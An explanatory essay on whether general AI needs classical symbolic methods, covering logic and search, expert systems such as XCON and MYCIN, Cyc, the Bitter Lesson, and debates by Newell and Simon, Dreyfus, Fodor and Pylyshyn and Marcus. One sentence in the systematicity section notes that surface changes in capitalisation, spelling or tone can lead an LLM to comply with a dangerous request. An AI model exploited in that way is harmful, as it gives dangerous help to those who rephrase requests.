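# Is expertise in classical symbolic AI needed to reach general intelligence?

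## What symbolic AI is, and what it would mean to need it

Symbolic artificial intelligence, often called classical AI, is the branch of AI that builds programs from readable symbols and explicit rules for handling them. Its main methods are logic, search and knowledge representation, which means writing facts and rules about the world in a formal language so that a program can draw conclusions from them. Symbolic AI led the field from the 1950s into the 1980s and kept much of its standing for some years afterwards, until programs that learn from data overtook it. These were chiefly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from examples. The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks.

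Researchers still dispute whether the older methods matter for general AI, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members that year whether neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought the networks would have to be combined with a large amount of symbolic AI. Others expect that scaling neural networks, chiefly by adding computing power, data and parameters, will be enough. If general AI needs the classical methods, its arrival may depend on how many people still know them.

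### Facts, rules and search in the wiring of a house

In lecture slides for their textbook, Poole and Mackworth (2023) represent the electrical wiring of a small house as a list of facts and rules. A fragment of that list is enough to show how a symbolic program works. It has three facts:

- `live_w3`: wire 3 carries current
- `up_s3`: switch 3 is up
- `ok_l2`: light 2 is in working order

and two rules, in which the arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and":

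- `live_w4 ← live_w3 ∧ up_s3`
- `lit_l2 ← live_w4 ∧ ok_l2`

(The full version derives the first fact from the outside supply and the state of a circuit breaker.) Writing these five lines is knowledge representation. Logic supplies the one kind of step the program needs, called modus ponens. Once the program has established every condition of a rule, it may add the rule's conclusion.

Both conditions of the first rule are among the facts, so the program adds `live_w4`. That completes the conditions of the second rule, so it adds `lit_l2`, which means that light 2 is on and was not one of the original facts. Neither rule can add anything more, so the program halts. Computer scientists call this forward chaining. Backward chaining reaches the same answer by starting with the question `lit_l2` and replacing it with the conditions that would establish it, `live_w4` and `ok_l2`. It then replaces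 `live_w4` with `live_w3` and `up_s3`. The remaining conditions are all known facts, so the answer is yes.

*Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section in an earlier edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, proves that forward chaining with rules this simple is sound (everything it derives follows from the facts and rules) and complete (it derives everything that follows). It also always halts, since it uses each rule at most once. Backward chaining, unlike forward chaining, ignores matters irrelevant to the question, but it can repeat work. It can also run for ever on circular rules such as "a if b" and "b if a", unless the programmer adds a check for cycles. Neither procedure protects against false facts. If somebody typed `up_s3` when the switch was down, the program would reason validly to the false conclusion that an unlit light was on.

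The program has to search when there is more than one possible way to prove something. Light 1 in the same house is controlled by two switches, like the ones at the top and bottom of a staircase, and it comes on when both are up or both are down. Switch 1 is now down and switch 2 is up. To check whether light 1 is on, the program tries one route for the current, which requires switch 1 to be up. Switch 1 is down, so the program backs up and tries the other route, which requires switch 2 to be down. This fails too, so the program can't prove that the light is on.

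Now suppose the program also has a goal, turning on light 1, and can take one kind of step, flipping a switch. It flips switch 3 in its model of the house and applies the rules. Light 2 goes out and light 1 stays off. It undoes that and flips switch 1. Both staircase switches are now up, the rules yield `lit_l1`, and the program returns its plan. With three switches, the search is trivial. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> positions, far too many to work through, so classical researchers put much of their effort into heuristics, rules of thumb about which steps to try first. A solver is a program that finds answers to formally stated problems, often by this kind of search and often with a guarantee that the answer is correct. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a formally written proof.

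John McCarthy, a founder of AI and its leading advocate of logic, valued this approach because a person can tell such a program something new. In a draft *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he contrasted it with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned numerical weights for features of a position, such as how many kings each side had. Checkers books describe a stratagem in which one king pins two enemy pieces against the edge of the board. The damage may come 30 moves later, too far ahead for the program's search, and its learned weights didn't make escaping the pin a high priority. A human player can learn the stratagem from a sentence. McCarthy wanted a program that could learn this way too, because having to know a program's inner workings to teach it resembled "education by brain surgery".

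### How a neural network and an LLM differ

A neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections, can handle the same house without any written rules. The switch positions go in as numbers, say 1 for up and 0 for down. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The last unit's number stands for "on" or "off". The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training runs recorded cases through the network, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, many thousands of times. The method also works where nobody could write down the rules, as in recognising a face. But the trained network contains only numbers, usually with no single weight that stands for "switch 3 is up", and there is no general guarantee that it will be right about combinations of switches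 missing from the training cases.

An LLM is a very large neural network that predicts text. It takes in a passage broken into short pieces, computes a probability for every piece that might come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason at length before answering. A good LLM that is given the wiring in plain English and asked about light 2 will write out steps much like the derivation above. But it generates each word from learned probabilities, whereas the logic program takes each step by a fixed rule of inference. Nobody has built a mechanism into the LLM that blocks invalid steps. Training may still have produced something inside the network that works like a rule, and experiments are needed to find out whether it has. Ordinary software called a harness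 passes the model information, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory.

### What Haugeland meant by GOFAI

The philosopher John Haugeland coined the phrase "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", or GOFAI, in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. Many writers now use it for classical, symbolic AI in general, including Boden (2014) in *GOFAI* and most journalists.

Haugeland used GOFAI more narrowly, for a theory of what thinking is. It held that people act intelligently because they can reason about things, and that reasoning is the automatic manipulation of symbols inside the mind. In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he said that intelligence on this view has two components, a large stock of factual knowledge about the world and a flexible ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from it.

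By that standard, much of symbolic AI is not GOFAI. Expert systems, which apply specialists' hand-written rules to a narrow job, are symbolic programs, but Haugeland excluded them in his book because their makers claimed nothing about psychology. The wiring program would also be excluded, since nobody offers it as a model of a mind. A hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner is not GOFAI either, because GOFAI's premise was that symbol manipulation would be enough.

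In his review of Haugeland's book, McCarthy objected that it treated AI as a branch of biology. He saw AI as a branch of computer science, like linear programming, that studies how a machine should decide how to achieve its goals with limited information and computing power. In his view, the theory behind the field is only that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour. He left the question of how far human thought is digital to psychologists and physiologists, and suggested that hormones might affect it in an analogue way.

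The disagreement affects what counts as evidence. A discovery that people do not think by manipulating symbols would sink GOFAI in Haugeland's sense and leave McCarthy's engineering claim where it was. There is a further difference between being enough and being necessary. GOFAI's failure to produce general intelligence on its own shows at most that symbol manipulation was not enough in the form its builders gave it. General AI might still be impossible without it. (The physical symbol system hypothesis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stated in 1976, asserted both that it is enough and that it is necessary.)

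### Four things that general AI might need

"General AI needs symbolic AI" can mean that general AI needs the ability to manipulate symbols, an explicit symbolic part inside the system, symbolic tools outside it, or people trained in the classical methods. Each of these claims can be true even if the next one is false.

Symbol manipulation means applying a rule to whatever fills its variables, as in algebra. Anyone who understands that x + x = 2x can apply it to 7, to 4,318 or to a number they have never seen before. The fact that a system has this ability does not show what mechanism produces it. An LLM that correctly multiplies two long numbers by writing out the partial products has done some symbol manipulation, although no programmer gave it a multiplication rule. A sceptic may reply that the same model will fail on longer numbers, and so has only a patchy imitation of the ability. Longer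 numbers are a fair test, and a network that passed it would have the ability without any explicit symbolic part.

Systems that have such a part alongside a neural network are called neurosymbolic. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a Go grandmaster, searched a tree of possible moves while neural networks predicted which branches were worth searching. Stockfish, the leading chess program, also pairs a neural network with a tree of legal moves. Programmers built the search into both systems, so neither calls an outside tool during a game.

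Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, built a neurosymbolic system that answers questions about pictures. A neural network recognises the objects, and a symbolic algorithm works out relations between them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told *Nature* that a pure network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with a hundredth. These are her own figures for one well-defined kind of question. They show that the symbolic part reduces the amount of training data needed, but they don't show that a network could not do the task without it.

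A system can also leave its symbolic work to outside software. Program-Aided Language, or PAL, has an LLM translate a problem from ordinary language into Python code. The computer runs the code, and the LLM puts the result back into words. Solvers, proof assistants and calculators can play the same role as the Python interpreter. Researchers disagree over whether a model that writes and runs code is doing symbolic AI, but such a system does depend on software that applies explicit rules to symbols. It depends much less on specialists in symbolic AI, because the Python interpreter already existed, the model writes the code, and an engineer who has never studied logic or knowledge representation can connect the two.

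Sometimes, though, the tool is of little use without somebody who understands it. The Cyc project began in 1984 with the aim of writing down common sense in a logical language called CycL. In a 2023 paper, its founder, Doug Lenat, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described asking GPT-3, an early LLM, to translate an English question into CycL. The question was about touching a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output at first amazed the Cyc team, but on a closer look they found many crucial errors, including a statement that the date was touching the object. It took people fluent in CycL to see this. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its output is little evidence of how well a current model would translate, but it shows the kind of mistake that a team without the expertise could miss.

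### The case for need

The argument that general AI needs classical expertise has five premises.

1. General intelligence requires symbol manipulation. Mathematics, programming and much everyday reasoning consist in applying a rule to cases that nobody has seen before.
2. Neural networks will not learn to do this reliably by themselves. They pick up patterns from examples, and those who hold this premise expect errors wherever a new case departs from the examples.
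3. So developers must add explicit symbolic parts.
4. People who know how to build such parts are becoming scarce, as students and jobs have moved to machine learning.
5. Without those people, the parts will be built late or not at all.

If all five hold, general AI will come later than trends in machine learning suggest.

The meaning of "need" changes over the course of the argument. Premise 1 concerns an ability, premise 3 a piece of machinery, and premises 4 and 5 a group of people. A critic could object at each change. Someone who accepts that general AI must manipulate symbols, and that networks do it badly unaided, might still think that an outside tool would be enough, whereas premise 3 requires a built-in part. The explicit part could even be used before the finished system runs. Google DeepMind trained the neural network in AlphaGeometry, its program for olympiad geometry, on artificial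 problems generated in a symbolic language. If a network could learn to reason only from such data, premise 2 would be true of it, because it would not have learned by itself, but the symbolic machinery would be part of its training.

Premise 5 depends on how hard it is to join a symbolic engine and a neural network. William Regli, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, compared the task to designing a "two-headed beast". His colleague Brandon Colelough thinks it pointless to ram the two together. He thinks the field needs much more research on how an AI system could monitor its own thinking and decide when to use each one, and that a system able to do this in any domain would itself amount to general AI. If he is right, the missing work is research, and it needs experts who can do it. If joining the two mostly means connecting existing software, a shortage of specialists should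 cause little delay. The premises also give no figure for the delay, so "late" in the conclusion could mean six months or thirty years.

### Which premises each camp rejects

Advocates of neurosymbolic AI accept premises 1 to 3. Marcus, the most vocal of them, thinks the argument is now being settled in his favour. IBM also backs neurosymbolic techniques as a path to general AI. But advocates need not accept the rest of the case. Colelough found that the number of academic papers on the subject rose sharply from about 2021, and an advocate who takes this as a sign that new researchers are joining the field will reject premise 4.

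Proponents of scaling reject premise 2, and therefore premise 3, which depends on it. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly outperformed attempts to build in human insight. In 2025 he said that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element to today's systems is "probably a mistake". He objects to the manual crafting, but he credits the success of the winning methods to learning and search, and search is a classical method.

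Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and in 2025 the chief AI scientist at Meta, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. That is an objection to premise 3. Even if networks reason badly by themselves, as premise 2 holds, adding a symbolic part might still be the wrong fix. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects only the "must". She told *Nature* that she will do anything that makes her robots better, and she would use symbols only where they help.

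Premise 1 has opponents too, mostly philosophers. Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that human expertise rests mainly on unconscious skill, which no set of formal rules can fully capture. Haugeland came to a similar view. In the interview with Pagondiotis, he called the symbol-manipulation paradigm misguided for two reasons. The first was the difficulty of deciding what is relevant. To translate "The box was in the pen", a program must pick out size as the relevant fact from everything it has stored about boxes, playpens and fountain pens, and the number of combinations becomes unmanageable. The second, which he found more telling, was that GOFAI had almost nothing to offer on perception and skilled action. He knew of no proof that the approach had to fail, but concluded that it was misguided because it had failed. He rejected the idea that symbol manipulation is the core of intelligence.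 Someone who agrees with him can still accept that a general AI must be able to do algebra, so the dispute over premise 1 is partly about how strongly to read "requires".

One can also accept premises 1 to 3 and reject the last two. Someone who expects LLMs to write the symbolic programs, call the solvers and translate knowledge into formal language has little reason to worry about a shortage of human specialists. Mao hopes that systems will go further and invent symbolic representations and algorithms beyond what people know. To the extent that machines do this work, general AI could depend heavily on symbolic methods and still arrive when one would expect from the machine-learning trends.

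## Why hand-written knowledge lost ground to learning

In the 1970s and 1980s, developers tried to give machines explicit knowledge on a commercial scale. They interviewed specialists, wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules, and ran the rules through an inference engine, a program that applies them by forward or backward chaining. Investment in these expert systems reached about $1 billion in 1985, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). Within a few years most people saw them as a failed technology, although some had worked very well. The reasons for their decline are relevant to what premise 3 would require today.

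### Two expert systems at work

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) built minicomputers to order. A typical machine had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables, which fitted together only in certain ways. DEC tried to write an ordinary program to turn a customer's order into a full specification, and failed. In 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote one out of rules. He named it R1, and DEC called it XCON. A rule might, for example, add a cable if the order included a disk drive but no cable to connect it. XCON chained forward from the order until the specification was complete. It did little searching, because its rules usually determined the next step.

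Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. But *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC had designed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor. Wright (1993) called upkeep R1's most serious drawback.

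Part of this burden came from DEC's products, which changed so often that any program for the job would have needed frequent updates. But with rules, a person had to find each one affected by a change, rewrite it, and check that it still worked with the others. Rules in such a system interact through a shared list of facts, so a new rule can add a fact that triggers an old rule the author has forgotten.

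MYCIN diagnosed infections and recommended treatment. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, used it as an example of a system that does one job with specialised knowledge, relying more on ready-made problem-solving tactics than on first principles. Its knowledge was written as explicit rules, so a doctor could inspect and dispute it. But even a program that diagnosed perfectly would have saved doctors little work, because diagnosis is, as Senator points out, a small part of what they do. An expert system could succeed at its task and still not be worth the cost of keeping its knowledge current.

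### The cost of extracting knowledge, and brittleness

Most of the cost of building an expert system came from finding out what the experts knew and writing it down. Practitioners called this the knowledge-engineering bottleneck. Several companies sold "shells", expert systems with an inference engine but no rules. Senator says the shells were not a viable business, because customers wanted the knowledge, which was the expensive part.

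The work was slow because people rely on much knowledge that they never put into words. The staff of Cyc, the common-sense project, ran into this with almost every sentence they examined. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. To understand both sentences, a program needs to know that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but not heads.

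A Cyc employee would write these facts in formal logic and then try to generalize them, for example from "horses have heads" to "animals have heads". The employee would also add that an animal normally has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another animal. All of these have exceptions, such as two-headed births and the mythical dog Cerberus, so the program must treat them as true only by default. This is a lot of work for one sentence about a horse, and the next sentence in the text will depend on other facts.

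The gaps that remain make a system brittle, meaning that its answers become unreliable at or beyond the edge of its knowledge. If somebody tells a program for diagnosing skin disease that a rusty old car has reddish spots, it may well diagnose measles. Each step follows from the rules, and no rule requires the patient to be alive, because no doctor would think to mention it. Bobrow and colleagues observed that systems like MYCIN often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge. A programmer can add a rule that excludes cars, but it won't help with the next case that nobody foresaw.

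Many builders gave each rule a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the rule supports its conclusion. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes how they ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would slightly outweigh another. Lenat considered this unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead compared arguments for and against a conclusion, using statements such as "assertion A is less likely than assertion B".

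### The frame problem

An action changes a few things and leaves almost everything else as it was. People take the second part for granted, but a program that reasons in logic can conclude it only from statements it has been given. In the house with the staircase switches, suppose switch 2 is up and somebody flips switch 1. Those two facts don't imply that switch 2 is still up, so the programmer must add a statement that flipping switch 1 leaves switch 2 alone. With three switches, each flip leaves two others unchanged, which makes six such statements. A program with 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts about the world might need nearly 100,000 of them. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem.

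The usual remedy is a rule that everything stays the same unless the action's description lists it as changed. The planning program in the previous section implicitly used this rule when it kept the state of every switch it had not flipped. The rule is enough when the programmer can list every direct effect of every action, as with light switches.

Specifying what changes is much harder for events in general, because it depends on the kind of thing involved. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Its makers had entered the rule that bronze stays bronze whether solid or liquid, but hadn't thought to add that a statue must roughly keep its shape. Logicians have found compact ways of writing "nothing else changes", but somebody still has to specify what does.

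### How search grows with depth

Even with all the right facts, a program may be unable to find the conclusion in time. If it has b choices at each step and the solution is d steps long, there are b<sup>d</sup> possible paths, a problem called the combinatorial explosion.

If there are ten choices at each step and a computer can check a million paths a second, finding a six-step solution requires checking at most 10<sup>6</sup> paths, which takes one second. Checking all 10<sup>12</sup> paths of twelve steps takes more than 11 days, and checking all those of eighteen steps takes over 30,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time.

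Cutting the number of choices helps far more. If a rule of thumb can safely discard half the choices at every step, the twelve-step search falls from 11 days to about four minutes, since 5<sup>12</sup> is only 244 million. But for a program that reasons in logic, every new fact or rule is potentially another choice, so the hand-written knowledge meant to make programs less brittle could make the search slower.

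### Cyc

Doug Lenat started Cyc because he thought expert systems failed at the edges of their domains for lack of common sense. He planned to write only part of this knowledge by hand, because he thought a program could not learn much from text until it already knew a good deal. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Lenat argued that word statistics could not show why. He planned to "prime the pump" with a million hand-written axioms. From the mid-1990s, Cyc was to use them to collect more knowledge by reading and by machine learning.

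By 1995 Lenat's team had spent a person-century writing roughly a million axioms about 100,000 concepts for Cyc, or about 12 minutes an axiom at 2,000 working hours a year. Lenat wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where learning could begin, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. By 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus, the effort had reached 2,000 person-years and the knowledge base held tens of millions of hand-written assertions. Software had sped up the work, but a person still checked every axiom before it went in. When Cycorp, the company that runs Cyc, experimented with larger teams, total output generally fell.

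Cyc can infer more than its number of assertions suggests. Recording separately that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take on the order of 100 million assertions. The Cyc team instead used the standard biological classification and one rule that treats two groups as separate unless one falls within the other. The project was feasible only because of generalisations like this.

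Speed was the other difficulty. Lenat and Marcus give an example in which a person watches their daughter take her first step, and the program has to work out whether the person is smiling. Six axioms are enough, including that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, and that people smile when something makes them happy. The program assumes that the person is not smiling, combines the axioms two at a time, and reaches a contradiction after about half a dozen steps. Because the axioms hold only by default, it concludes that the person is probably smiling. The process is much slower when the program has to find those six axioms among tens of millions.

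Cyc originally had a general theorem prover, a program that could in principle reason about any question, as a last resort. Lenat reported that more than a million queries in a row had called on it and run out of time. About ten years before Lenat and Marcus's 2023 paper, his team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One stores chains of location in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without tracing every link from city to galaxy. With these reasoners, Lenat and Marcus say, Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long in seconds. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they took shortcuts and often wrote another reasoner. So the team had to extract methods of reasoning from people, as well as facts.

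Cyc did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for banks that flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and the system applied the common-sense rule that people who sit together know each other. The inference was useful, but the system was still far from a machine that learns by reading. Stephen Wolfram, who makes software for symbolic mathematics, sympathised with Lenat's aims. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" and admitted that he had never managed to use it.

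Cyc is a single project, which limits what one can conclude from it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research possibly because it was a closed system. Outsiders could not easily test it or build on it, and an open project might have done better. But Cyc also missed its own target of starting to learn on its own in the mid-1990s. In 2023 Lenat was proposing to join it to LLMs, which had learned from text without it. LLMs now routinely work out who "they" are in sentences like the one about the police. In this respect Lenat was wrong about what statistics could do, though in 2023 he and Marcus still found odd mistakes in ChatGPT's answers. It wrote that Romeo commits suicide, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

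### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton turned this kind of history into a general argument. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, rests it on four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
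4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

The falling price of computing is behind all four. Over the few years of a typical research project, the available computing power looks roughly fixed, so adding human knowledge seems the only way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes vastly cheaper, and methods that can use the extra power overtake those that can't. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge also does harm, because it takes time away from work on general methods and complicates systems in ways that leave them less able to benefit from computing power.

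Between 1995 and 2023, the labour behind each assertion in Cyc fell at most about fivefold, and perhaps not at all, depending on how many "tens of millions" of assertions there were. Over the same period, the price of computing would fall about 16,000-fold if it halved every two years.

Sutton's evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others won with statistical models that did much more calculation and contained much less knowledge of speech. Neural networks later used even more calculation and even less built-in knowledge. In vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but have since replaced them with networks that learn what to look for.

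Expert systems fit the first three observations well but the fourth less neatly, because learning was only part of the reason they declined. In Senator's account, developers absorbed rule processing into ordinary business software, including Oracle's databases, where it became one technique among many. Researchers pursuing general intelligence turned to learning, but hand-written rules remained in use for narrow tasks.

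Sutton favours search, a method of classical AI, because he thinks that it can scale without limit, as learning can, so readers who take him to reject classical AI altogether are mistaken. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Sutton wants developers to build in only general methods by which a machine can make its own discoveries, and to leave out what people have already discovered about space, objects or symmetry. His essay contains no argument against logic or solvers as such. His optimism about search needs qualifying, since a thousandfold gain in computing allowed only three more steps in the example above. Search makes good use of extra computing when something else narrows the choices, and in Go that was partly a learned estimate of how good a position is.

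### Replies to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that human ingenuity had moved into the design of the networks. Image-recognition networks, for example, use convolution, which applies the same small detector at every point in a picture. This builds in the knowledge that a cat is the same thing on the left of a picture as on the right, so nobody needs to train the network separately for each position. Sutton had already acknowledged convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision systems keep, and he can fairly say that it is tiny beside the hand-written knowledge it replaced. Still, it makes the lesson a matter of degree, because a little built-in structure of the right general kind can be worth having, and symbolic machinery might be another example of such structure.

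DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods plus computing power keep winning, but asks how wide a range of problems this covers. Sutton's examples favour these methods, because a game has a clear winner, and speech and images are available in enormous quantities. The pattern also depends on computing continuing to get cheaper, and Sutton's essay gives no test for recognising a problem where it would break down. Common sense once looked like an obvious example of such a problem, but LLMs have since learned a great deal of it.

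Sutton doubts that LLMs are the best example of his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that they exploit massive computation, but pointed out that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He thinks they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs to predict what will happen and learn from the result. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs. He therefore disagrees with those who think scaling LLMs will be enough, but his view does not support premise 3, because his remedy is more learning.

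### What the failure leaves open

Some advocates of neurosymbolic AI draw the same conclusion from Cyc as its critics do. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) wants explicit symbolic checkpoints inside AI systems so that people can inspect a decision before it takes effect, but cites Cyc as evidence that people cannot hand-build a symbolic system as broad as an LLM. Experts can write the rules for a narrow field such as theorem proving. For anything broader, Yang proposes using methods that learn from data to merge the many existing symbolic systems.

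The record is strong evidence against one version of premise 3, in which people write down what a general AI needs to know. It is much weaker evidence against a version in which the explicit part is a search procedure, a logic or a solver, and the knowledge comes from learning. The first version needs large teams to record and update facts, while the second needs people who understand inference methods. At DEC, the rules that went out of date every year were about cables and disk drives, while forward chaining worked as well for new computers as for old ones.

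## Does general intelligence require symbol manipulation?

The best-known version of premise 1 is the physical symbol system hypothesis. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University proposed it in a 1975 lecture and published it the next year. The troubles of expert systems and Cyc do not refute it, because a system can manipulate symbols without people entering its knowledge by hand.

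### What Newell and Simon claimed

Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* as a machine that holds symbol structures and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy them. A symbol can be any physical pattern. It stands for a thing if the system can use the symbol to affect that thing, or to behave in ways that depend on that thing. In the wiring program, `up_s3` stands for a real switch in this sense only if something connects the two, such as a sensor that updates the fact when somebody flips the switch. The system must also be able to carry out processes that its own symbols stand for, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

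The hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", where "general" means the scope of intelligence that people show. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system.

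Newell and Simon's evidence that symbol manipulation is sufficient for general intelligence was two decades of programs that solved puzzles, played chess and scheduled work. Their evidence that it is necessary came from psychology, where symbolic programs had become the leading models of how people solve problems. They also argued that their hypothesis had no serious competitor, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. They presented the hypothesis as empirical, like the germ theory of disease, and accepted that it could be false.

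Premise 1 requires only that symbol systems be necessary for general intelligence, not sufficient. The argument that they are necessary because no competing explanation exists is much weaker than it was in 1976, because neural networks now do many of the things that Newell and Simon wanted to explain. The necessity claim therefore holds only if those networks turn out to be symbol systems themselves.

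Every LLM runs on a digital computer, which is more or less what Newell and Simon defined as a symbol system, but that doesn't show that the LLM itself is one. A computer simulating a hurricane is also a symbol system, and nobody concludes that hurricanes are. Newell and Simon said explicitly that they were claiming more than that a universal computer can carry out any computation. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) stretches the definition in another way, by treating each unit of a network as a symbol with a number attached. Even a simple network, in which signals pass only from input to output, then counts as a "hybrid symbol system". A definition this wide protects the claim that general intelligence requires a symbol system, but makes the claim useless as advice, since a developer can meet the requirement without adding anything symbolic to a network. Only the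 narrower sense of symbol manipulation, applying a rule to whatever fills its variables, is worth testing.

### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus thought that Newell and Simon had mistaken the way beginners behave for intelligence in general. A learner driver watches the speedometer and changes gear at the speed the instructor gave. An experienced driver changes gear by the feel of the engine and the road, and often can't say what rule he follows. Defenders of symbolic AI replied that the rule had become unconscious. Dreyfus saw no evidence for this beyond a prior conviction that there must be a rule. He thought the expert had stopped using the rule and responded to the situation as a whole, guided by experience of many similar ones.

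He also argued that rules alone can't account for a skill like driving, even in principle. Any rule about changing gear has exceptions, for ice or a steep hill or a passenger who feels sick. To decide whether an exception applies, the driver would need another rule, which has exceptions of its own, so at some point the driver must see what matters without using a rule.

This was a good objection to expert systems, and neural networks have since supported part of it by learning perceptual skills from examples. It is a weaker objection to premise 1, because people are beginners at most things, and following instructions for an unfamiliar task is one of the most useful things they can do. Someone who has never played a certain board game can read the rules and start making legal moves. A general AI would have to be able to do this too. Dreyfus gives a reason to doubt that intelligence consists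 entirely of symbol manipulation, but not that it includes some.

### The argument from systematicity

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, both defenders of symbols, made an argument against neural networks that has four premises.

1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".
2. A symbolic system is systematic by design. The two thoughts consist of the same symbols in the same kind of structure, so a process that can build one can build the other.
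3. A neural network is not systematic by design. Someone could wire or train one to represent the first thought but not the second.
4. A theory of the mind should explain why people are systematic, and not leave it as a coincidence.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind works on structured symbols. They allowed that it might run on a neural network, but the network would then merely implement a symbol system, much as transistors implement a word processor.

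*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two criticisms of the argument. Some critics built specialised networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed, while others argued that people are less systematic than the first premise implies. The third premise has held up well in one respect, because researchers found that newer network designs did not solve the problem by themselves and that networks trained on perfectly systematic data could still fail to generalise systematically.

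LLMs do better. Griffiths and colleagues point out that these models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, such as by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. But a change of capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead an LLM to comply with a dangerous request, which looks more like the patchy thinking that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted. Human thinking is patchy too. Like LLMs, people judge the validity of an argument less well when its content conflicts with what they know about the world. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the gap between networks and people remains but is smaller than ever before.

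The fourth premise limits how far the argument applies to AI, because it is a requirement for theories of the human mind, and an engineer can ignore it. If a network learns to handle both sentences about John and Mary, it works just as well whether or not its design guaranteed that result. Without that guarantee, though, the network may have gaps that nobody has found.

### Marcus on variables

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Gary Marcus gave a more precise diagnosis, that ordinary networks lack variables. In one of his examples, a network with one input and one output for each digit must learn to return whatever binary number it receives. The network trains only on even numbers, such as 0010 and 1100, and then receives 1111 as a test.

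Every even binary number ends in 0, so the correct value for the last output is 0 in every training example, and training adjusts the weights until that output always gives 0. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, so the weights leading from the last input, which is also always 0, never change. Given 1111, the network outputs 1110. Most people who saw the same examples would answer 1111, because they would have guessed the rule "the output is x, where x is the input".

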